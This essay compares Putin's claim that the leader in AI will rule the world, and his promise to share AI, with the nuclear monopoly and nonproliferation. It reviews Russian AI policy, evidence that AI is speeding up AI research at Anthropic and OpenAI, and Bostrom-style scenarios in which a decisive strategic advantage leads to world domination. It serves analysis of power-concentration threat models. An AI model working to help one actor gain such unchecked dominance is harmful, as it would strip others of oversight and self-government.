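# The claim that the leader in AI will rule the world, and the promise to share AI, compared with nuclear nonproliferation

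## What did Putin claim and promise about AI in 2017, and what does he say now?

On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told an audience of schoolchildren that whoever led in artificial intelligence (AI) would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly on it, and that Russia, if it took the lead, would share AI with other countries as it shares nuclear technology. The remark about ruling the world became one of the best-known sentences about AI and international politics, but people quote the rest far less often. On 26 November 2026 Putin revised his claim about ruling the world, saying that even the newest AI no longer guarantees superiority.

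Putin himself made the comparison with nuclear technology. Since the 1950s, states have sold one another reactors and fuel while trying to stop the spread of bombs, so his promise to share AI can be judged against a long record of what "sharing" a powerful technology can mean.

### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

Putin spoke about AI on the Day of Knowledge, the start of the Russian school year, during a 45-minute televised "open lesson" from Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow. RT's *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017), from the Russian state broadcaster, put the audience at more than a million, with students and teachers from 16,000 schools taking part. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives his opening remarks in English. He does not mention AI in them but dwells on competition, telling the children that some countries have far more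 people than Russia and some have much more effective technology and administration, so Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. AI came up later in the lesson, and the English quotations of that passage come from news organisations.

RT translates Putin's sentence as "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) words it slightly differently. The Russian news agency Regnum's *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России* has the original, in which the leader will be *vlastelin mira*. "Ruler" is a little weak for *vlastelin*, an elevated word for a lord or master that Russians know from the title of *The Lord of the Rings*. Neither RT nor the Associated Press reports Putin explaining how a lead in AI would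 turn into rule. The closest he comes is a prediction, in the Associated Press report, that drones will fight future wars and that a side which loses its drones will have to surrender. Elon Musk replied within days that competition for AI superiority would most likely cause a third world war, according to The Moscow Times' *After Putin's AI Comments, Elon Musk Imagines World War III* (2017).

The Associated Press quotes Putin as saying that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". A CNN report carried by GantNews says he wanted to keep a monopoly out of any particular "pair of hands". Some outlets had reported the lesson as a Russian plan to take over the world, and the journalist Meyer (2017) cited the monopoly remark to correct them in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. But Putin's claim about ruling the world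 requires only a leader, who, unlike a monopolist, may have rivals close behind. He did not say whether the claim would still hold if the runner-up were only a few months behind.

Putin's promise to share AI was conditional: "If we become leaders in this area, we will share this know-how". In RT's translation, he went on to say that the whole world would benefit, and that Russia would share the know-how in the same way that it shares its nuclear technologies today. The Associated Press left out the condition and reported that Russia would be ready to share. The omission matters because Russia did not lead in 2017 and does not lead now, so the condition has never been met. The translations also differ on what he offered. RT and the Associated Press have "know-how", while CNN has "our technology", which Russia would share as it does "atomic and nuclear technology". These are different offers,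 because a country could receive a good deal of technology, nuclear or digital, without acquiring much know-how.

### What there is to share

Nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs both depend on a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split further atoms. A bomb needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain such a reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and around 90 per cent for weapons. Most enrichment plants now do this by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material, so enrichment is a standard example of a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a chemical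 plant can extract it afterwards.

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to more states or groups. The main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

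The corresponding object in AI is a model, which consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights are just a large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Many companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Training and running a model both take computing power, called compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, generally take the most compute to train.

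A country that "has AI" may have access, which is permission to use a system that its owner runs and can withdraw, as when a ministry pays for a foreign company's chatbot. Or it may have know-how, which is the knowledge and skill to build and run the technology without the supplier, as when a laboratory can train a comparable model on its own chips. Open weights fall somewhere between. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but it is of little use without the compute to run it, and having it does not give a country the knowledge to train a successor. Nuclear trade has gradations too, because a country can operate an imported reactor on imported fuel for decades without learning to enrich uranium.

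Putin has himself given a reason to distinguish access from know-how. In August 2026 he called Russia probably the only country with skills across the whole nuclear energy chain, according to Vzglyad's *Путин назвал Россию абсолютным лидером мировой ядерной энергетики*. A month later he praised the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, which builds more reactors abroad than any competitor, for technologies that often nobody else has, according to Life.ru's *Путин оценил уникальные разработки Росатома*. Even allowing for salesmanship, these claims fit poorly with the idea that Russia has been giving its nuclear know-how to the entire world.

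### From leadership to sovereignty

Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019. Since then, his main platform for discussing AI has been AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference organised by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. At the November 2023 conference, he warned specifically against a Western monopoly. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight 'Dangerous' Western Monopoly* (2023) quotes him calling the monopolistic dominance of foreign AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible". He was now concerned with who supplied AI to Russians, a narrower question than the one he had raised in 2017 about who might control it worldwide. His complaint was largely cultural. He said models trained on English-language data could behave as if Russian science, music and literature did not exist. He thought bans on development were futile because the work would move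 elsewhere, but he expected states to want an agreement once they felt the threat of AI's uncontrolled spread.

In December 2024, Putin again offered to share AI, this time without making the offer conditional on Russia leading. In the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), he promised the Global South and East "consultative and technical assistance", help with generative models in languages other than Russian, and joint projects based on "equal access to knowledge, technology, and scientific achievements". He also hoped that Russia would borrow its partners' achievements. But he wanted Russia to take part as an equal in the race for "strong" AI, meaning AI that surpasses humans in key activities, and he still wanted it to become a world leader in both making and using the technology.

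Russia launched the AI Alliance Network at the conference to carry out this cooperation. TRT World reported that national AI associations from Brazil, China, India and South Africa, Russia's partners in the BRICS group, had joined, along with others from countries including Serbia and Indonesia. Sberbank described the network's purposes as joint research on technology and regulation, and opportunities to sell AI products in members' markets. Its description included no commitment by members to share model weights or computing power.

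A year later Putin emphasised independence. In November 2025 he said that Russia "cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems" and that Russian specialists should train and supervise the country's models at every stage (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*). Nuclear Engineering International (2025) reported that he planned to power data centres from large nuclear plants and from small floating and land-based ones, and that he was ready to offer such packages to partners abroad. The offer included nuclear technology, which he had used in 2017 as an analogy for sharing AI.

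In May 2026, at the Eurasian Economic Forum in Astana, Putin said that Russia had helped to establish an international AI alliance of scientific, academic and business communities. RT's *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026) does not explain how this relates to the network of 2024, and the two may overlap. He also proposed a high-level meeting in Russia in 2027 on sovereign AI models, linked computing and energy infrastructure, and adapting AI to local needs. According to Qazinform's *Putin highlights Russia's AI ambitions at Eurasian Forum*, he said that states and transnational corporations were already competing for leadership and that Russia was among the few countries able to create a sovereign platform, but that working with friends and partners was "of enormous importance". The proposal eases the tension between sovereignty and sharing, because Russia was offering to help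 its partners have their own models and so depend less on the present leaders.

### The revision of 26 November 2026

Putin revised this claim at the next AI Journey. In Pravda.ru's English report (2026), he recalls in the first person having said that a country which achieved leadership in AI would become "master of the world". He then says that the situation has changed dramatically, and that merely possessing the latest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority or sustainable long-term development. The summaries by TASS and Expert's *Владимир Путин призвал не допустить использования ИИ против России* instead present the old claim as something people in general used to believe. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) presents the speech as a revision of his own words, but summarises those words as a claim about monopoly, although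 he had spoken of a leader.

Putin still talks about leading. He said that to hold a leading position, a country has to get people and autonomous systems working together and rebuild its management, production, economy and social services for that purpose. On this view, a country needs good models, but the contest is decided largely by how well a society uses them. That is a considerable change from 2017, but a smaller one than the headlines suggest. His view still allows that a country with both the best models and the best use of them would dominate the rest.

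In 2017 Putin hoped that nobody would monopolize AI. He now predicts that as AI penetrates every part of the economy and daily life, it will cease to be an exclusive commodity and become something that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize". TASS's translation calls this a "public good", which to an economist means a thing that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person's use does not diminish. The Russian phrase in Life.ru's *Путин заявил, что ИИ должен работать на благо общества* is *obshchestvennoe dostoyanie*, which is closer to "common property" and is also the ordinary Russian term for the public domain in copyright.

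Other parts of the speech suggest that it has not. Putin warned that Russia must not again be in a position where someone abroad can press a "button" and make everything stop working, as happened when foreign software suppliers left the country. He wanted Russian foundation models, Russian requirements for their safety and behaviour, and a screen on smartphones that lets the owner choose between domestic and foreign AI. If AI were already common property, Russia would not need to fear being cut off. The two positions are consistent only if access is distinguished from know-how, since the use of AI may spread almost everywhere while the ability to build it, and to cut others off, stays with a few. Putin did not draw that distinction, and his forecast is much more persuasive for access than for know-how.

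### The view from behind

Russia's main AI developers are Sberbank, which makes the GigaChat models, and the technology company Yandex. In December 2024, TRT World listed Russia among ten countries developing their own generative models. It also reported that Russia ranked 31st of 83 countries on Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, behind the United States, China, India and Brazil, and 29th of 36 on a Stanford University measure. The major chipmakers had stopped exporting to Russia because of sanctions over the war in Ukraine, and Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, acknowledged in 2023 that GPUs were the hardest hardware to replace.

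Those rankings are two years old, but later evidence does not suggest that Russia is at the frontier. In May 2026 RT reported, citing a company source, that a new Yandex model had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on 56 per cent of business-related benchmark tasks. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller, cheaper model, so the comparison shows little more than that Yandex has a competent commercial product. Putin bases his case for Russia on people and energy. He said in November that Russian researchers are among the most cited in the field, and Regnum reported that the Russian team had won the most gold medals at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence three years running. Putin conceded that some countries spend far more. In Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) he adds that the most advanced models are increasingly expensive to build, that their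 commercial success is probably not guaranteed, and that the banks lending to such projects are taking a risk.

A country in this position has good reasons to favour sharing, because it stands to receive more than it gives and its promise requires nothing of it until it leads. Putin came close to stating the benefit on 1 December 2026, in TASS's *Big tech can't gatekeep AI*: "Corporations spend the money, and then it spreads throughout the world". The revised claim also suits Russia, whose distance from the frontier matters less if the newest models confer no lasting superiority.

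The claim may be true even if it is convenient, and convenience cannot fully explain the change, because Russia was behind in 2017 too. Putin probably had a different purpose then. He was urging schoolchildren to choose careers in science, and the prospect of ruling the world gave them a reason to hurry. Nine years later, with other countries ahead, repeating the 2017 statement would imply that one of them will soon rule the world, including Russia.

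Russia has started to share some of its AI even though it doesn't lead the field. According to Regnum, it now offers its partners in Eurasian integration both its models and the methods for training them. Training methods are know-how in the full sense, so offering them is closer to what Putin described in Yaroslavl than offering technical advice or a data centre with a reactor attached. The value to the partners depends on how good the models are and whether the partners can get the chips they need.

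## What would have to be true for the leader in AI to rule the world?

Putin's phrase "ruler of the world" could mean several things. In the weakest sense, the leader in AI gains influence through a richer economy, a better-equipped army and more say over the rules other countries follow. Few people would dispute that, and it hardly makes AI unusual, since steam power and electricity did as much for the countries that used them best.

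A much stronger claim is that the leader gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". A state could have this ability for years without using it. Combined with Putin's wording that whoever leads will rule, the claim also makes AI a winner-take-all contest, in which even a small lead brings nearly all of the gain.

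The strongest claim is that the leader's dominance would be permanent. Bostrom calls the end state a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. Past empires lost power when their subjects revolted or their neighbours learned to make the same weapons, so anyone who predicts permanence has to explain why this would not happen again. The usual explanation is that a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI would no longer depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

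Greater influence requires very little beyond the lead itself. For a decisive strategic advantage, four things have to be true. The lead must persist or grow, and it must convert into military or economic power. Rivals must fail to copy or sabotage the leader's systems in time. The leader must also be able and willing to use its advantage. For permanent dominance, all four conditions must stay true indefinitely. The conditions are connected because fast progress both widens the lead and leaves rivals less time to react, so much of the argument is about speed.

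Whether the leader in AI would be able and willing to rule the world gets less attention than it deserves. The leader may be a company, although Putin spoke in November of a country achieving leadership. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, argues that if private laboratories built superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every field, they could launch cyberattacks or make exotic weapons themselves. A government also doesn't automatically control the firms on its territory. Segal recounts how Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. The leader may also be unwilling to rule the world, as the United States did not try to conquer it when it alone had the bomb.

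### How a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

The belief that a lead in AI differs from a lead in steel or shipbuilding rests mostly on a feedback argument. Boaz Barak of OpenAI gave a short version, which appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Barak says that a number gets smaller as models get better, that clever ideas make it smaller, and that better models are better at having clever ideas.

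The argument starts from the fact that AI researchers do most of their work on computers. They write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and AI systems can do a growing share of this. A better model therefore speeds up the research that produces the next model, which speeds up research again. A rival may go through exactly the same stages a year later. The gap in capability would stay constant if progress were steady, but it grows as progress accelerates, even though the rival is still only a year behind.

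The same lag gives the leader a larger advantage when capability grows faster. Suppose the follower is always 12 months behind and capability doubles at a fixed interval. If capability doubles every 6 months, it doubles twice during the lag, so the leader is 4 times ahead. If it doubles every month, it doubles twelve times, so the leader is 4,096 times ahead.

The gap would take a year to open fully. Three months after the leader moves from six-monthly to monthly doublings, it has gained three doublings, while the follower, still doubling every six months, has gained half of one. Added to the original two, that makes a lead of four and a half doublings, or a factor of about 23. The gap also depends heavily on the lag. A follower that stole the leader's weights, or learned enough from its publications to get within three months of it, would face a gap of 8 times instead of 4,096. Fast feedback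 therefore makes copying far more valuable to the follower and secrecy far more valuable to the leader.

Feedback does not guarantee acceleration, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the test that many models of the process use. The test depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, any extra research effort comes from more efficient software. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the effort available for the next round, so progress keeps accelerating. When *r* is below 1, diminishing returns slow progress.

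Past data may make *r* look too high. Some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. Companies have kept enlarging their training runs, so some of the gain they credit to better algorithms comes from the extra compute. During a sudden burst of software progress, compute would barely grow. Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much. With his illustrative numbers, an apparent gain of about 3 times falls to 2.5 times. He is guessing at how companies measure, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

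### What the word "capability" leaves out

No single number measures AI capability, though the example treats capability as a number that can double. The closest measure is algorithmic efficiency, where a 4,096-fold lead would mean the leader needs 1/4,096 of the compute to get the same result. That measure leaves out how much compute each side owns and everything else that makes a state powerful, such as factories, energy, trained people and allies. It also leaves out the time physical work takes, since a laboratory with superb software may design a better missile in an afternoon but still wait years for the production line.

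The leader's power also depends on whether its AI is good enough for a particular task. To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would have to find nearly all of the rival's missiles, including those on submarines. If its AI cannot do that, the rival can still destroy the leader's cities, however large the leader's advantage in AI. For other tasks, such as finding a software flaw before a rival does, a small advantage may be enough.

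People who expect one actor to outgrow the rest reply that it would not need to fight. *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation that also publishes Davidson's newsletter, examines this possibility. If AI systems and robots could do nearly all work, including making more AI systems and robots, a larger economy could grow faster than a smaller one. The arithmetic of the fixed lag would then apply to production as well as software, and the leading country's share of world output could rise until the other countries' shares were negligible. Segal describes a milder version, in which followers never catch up because models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital while also improving themselves.

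This route needs more to go right for the leader than the software argument does. The leader's factories would need so much land, minerals and energy that it might need the cooperation of other countries, which could demand a share in return and would have years to notice what was happening. But this route does answer the point about nuclear submarines, since a country that merely grows very rich gives its rivals no obvious moment to retaliate.

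### Has the feedback begun?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure might be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. The index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

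METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. In the hypothetical example, doubling the pace would cut the doubling time from 6 months to 3 and raise the leader's advantage from 4 times to 16. That is a large gap for a competitor to close, but far smaller than 4,096 times.

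One reason for caution is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. In July, when Anthropic was reporting 8 times as many merged lines of code, METR (2026) had already pointed out that such claims are hard to interpret because nobody knows how to translate lines of code into research progress.

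A rival explanation is that Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's models had their own speed-up of about 2 times in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. No such jump is visible for Anthropic until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right, the pattern fits poorly with the idea that a lead compounds, because OpenAI sped up first and pulled ahead for a while, and then Anthropic caught up.

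*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which OpenAI published in November and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models on OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose only from about 40 to 47 per cent.

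*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these scores, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast, and the figures alone do not show what caused the change.

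OpenAI credits the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though it says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks ordinary causes could explain nearly all of it. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of human research and a backlog of unused compute took effect together. Such a catch-up would end once the backlog was gone. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

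Broader measures show a much smaller change. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 per cent higher. On 5 December, METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which a score for predicting the next token does not capture.

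The work AI does inside the laboratories is better documented than the causes of the curves. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run but 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. Some of the improvement may reflect changes in the tasks researchers chose to hand over.

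People still come up with most of the ideas behind OpenAI's models, but AI now contributes to some. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of their ideas.

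An experiment from July gives a rough idea of how far AI models then lagged behind people in AI research. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* puts the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gained, so people could have achieved perhaps 4 per cent with the full budget. The companies behind both models have since released stronger ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses more recent data and finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete reliably in real work grew much more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts predicted.

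Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argues that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, and that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent it. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. The parallel is serious because the results in mathematics came suddenly, but a mathematician can check a proof without a data centre, while many ideas in AI research need expensive experiments. METR also said it was not confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times during the investigation.

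AI is already speeding up AI research, probably substantially at Anthropic. Nobody has shown that this process can sustain itself, which the example of monthly doublings requires. Even if it can, it would not necessarily favour one country or company, since several could enter it within months of each other.

### Inventors and adopters

Even a lasting lead in research gives a country power only if its economy or army puts the research to use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this step decided past contests between great powers. He holds that the larger gains come from spreading a general-purpose technology, one used across most of an economy, through many industries over decades. In the more familiar account, a country rises by inventing and dominating the most advanced new industry.

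In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the American spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts, which depended on a large supply of mechanical engineers with ordinary training. A century later, Japan won much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy. If Ding's thesis holds for AI, a country with a slightly worse model and a million people who know how to use it could do better than the country that built the best one. This is close to what Putin now says about rebuilding management and production around AI.

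One answer to Ding is that he explains which economy pulls ahead over several decades, while a decisive strategic advantage might come from a few military uses long before the technology has spread. Another is that earlier technologies needed trained people to install and adapt them, whereas AI may supply some of that skill itself. His cases also cannot show what happens when a technology improves itself, since technologies like the electric motor could not do so.

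These differences are real, but AI spreads slowly even where we would expect it to spread quickly. OpenAI's staff have the newest agents and every reason to use them, yet in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Some of that gap must come from differences in their jobs. Still, if use varies almost tenfold inside the company that makes the agents, an army or a health service is unlikely to adopt them everywhere at once.

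Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society more than progress in capabilities does. The essay builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, highlights the example of medicine. AI may find candidate drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody redesigns them. A country with a 12-month lead in drug discovery might therefore have no lead in treated patients.

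Kapoor and colleagues contrast their view with what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles, which they associate with many heads of AI companies. But a determinist need not claim that it would overcome every institutional obstacle, since cyberattacks need no clinical trials and a frightened government can waive its procurement rules. The argument from institutions is therefore strongest against the idea that a leader would outgrow everyone economically, and weaker against the idea that it would gain a sudden advantage in a few kinds of conflict. The argument also allows for a different kind of leader, a country that could gain a good deal from models everybody has by reforming its institutions faster than others.

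The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests a further objection. Acquiring the bomb changes how every other state must treat its owner, but AI has no equivalent threshold. Each improvement makes a planner or a programmer somewhat more effective, and last year's model keeps most of its uses when a better one appears. If strategic value increases gradually in this way, the runner-up in a close race gets nearly as much as the winner. Michael Horowitz, who opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with Putin's sentence, argued that AI resembles the combustion engine or electricity more than any particular weapon. He also thought that commercial development could spread its military uses quickly and so limit the advantage of moving first.

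Continuity protects the runner-up only while the gap is small. Firearms improved gradually for centuries, yet at Omdurman in 1898 a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 12,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about 50 of its own. Smooth progress can also produce abrupt results, as OpenAI found when a modest fall in log-perplexity brought a rush of new mathematics. Anyone who concludes that no leader could dominate because AI's value is continuous is assuming that the leader will stay only a little ahead, which contradicts the feedback argument. Having the bomb is also partly a matter of degree, since a state with one untested device and a state with hundreds of missiles on submarines can both be said to have it.

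## What did the United States gain from being the only nuclear power?

The United States was near the bottom of that range for most of the four years in which it alone had the bomb, from August 1945 to August 1949. Those years are the closest thing in history to a test of what Putin said in Yaroslavl. The United States had a monopoly on a technology that everybody recognised as revolutionary, but it did not come to rule the world. It offered to give the monopoly up, and its main rival, the Soviet Union, turned the offer down.

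The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war in the same week contributed. It is much harder to say what the monopoly achieved after that.

### A monopoly with very few bombs

In September 1945 the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, there was then enough fissile material for one or two. The official stockpile figures for the following years come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. A reference table by Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures.

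| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

By the official count, the stockpile did not pass the air force's minimum until 1949, the year the monopoly ended. Even these figures overstate how much of the arsenal was ready to use. When the new Atomic Energy Commission reported to President Harry Truman in April 1947 on what it had inherited from the army, none of the bombs was fully assembled. The enormous arsenal that people associate with the Cold War came later. By 1960 the United States had 18,638 weapons with nearly 5,000 times the explosive power of the 1949 stockpile, but by then the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons.

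### What the monopoly achieved against the Soviet Union

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, took a hawkish line in 1945 and expected the bomb to strengthen his position with the Soviet Union. By the end of the year he had realised that it was not helping, and he adopted a plan for international control instead (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The monopoly did not stop Soviet-backed communists from consolidating their power in Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, or from seizing it in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The Red Army was already in most of these countries, and Soviet leaders had no reason to believe that Truman would bomb a Soviet city over who governed Romania.

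In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type that had attacked Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, but these planes lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. American and British transport planes supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The nuclear monopoly did not deter the blockade. It may have helped deter an attack on the transport planes, which Soviet forces did not shoot down, but Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war three years after the Second World War.

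The best case for the monopoly's value is that it let the United States send most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe. Many officials regarded the bomb as a substitute for the troops they no longer had. Nobody can know whether it prevented an invasion, because Stalin may never have intended one. In the late 1940s, the American military mostly believed that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid fighting. Protecting allies with fewer troops was a considerable gain, but it counts as "ruling" only in the weakest sense, that of having influence.

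### Why the United States did not fight to keep it

A country with a monopoly can try to preserve it by attacking anyone who is about to break it. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz, favoured using force against the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, although a well-known pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace, and one member of an audience remembered him recommending a nuclear attack. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept international control of atomic energy or have its atomic plants bombed by the United States.

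Truman's government had political reasons to refuse. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles. But the military obstacles are more relevant to Putin's claim. American planners did not know where most of the targets were, and the Soviet atomic plants were widely dispersed. The Soviet Union had kept about 175 divisions, against fewer than 800,000 Western troops on the continent. The United States could have devastated several Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would probably have occupied much of Europe, including the countries the United States was trying to protect, for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe put the likely deaths in the millions on the Soviet side and in the hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, though they say they have no firm source for these numbers.

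American restraint in these years is therefore weak evidence that a country with overwhelming power may choose not to use it. The United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, so we cannot infer from its conduct how a country with one would behave.

Overconfidence also helps explain why the United States did not start a preventive war. One American war plan, Pincher, assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and a government that expects to stay ahead for another decade has little reason to start a war now. Talk of preventive war in Congress and among the public did not grow much until 1950, after the Soviet test had made such a war more dangerous.

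### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. An American intelligence report from earlier that year had given mid-1953 as the most likely date and 1950 as the earliest possible, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

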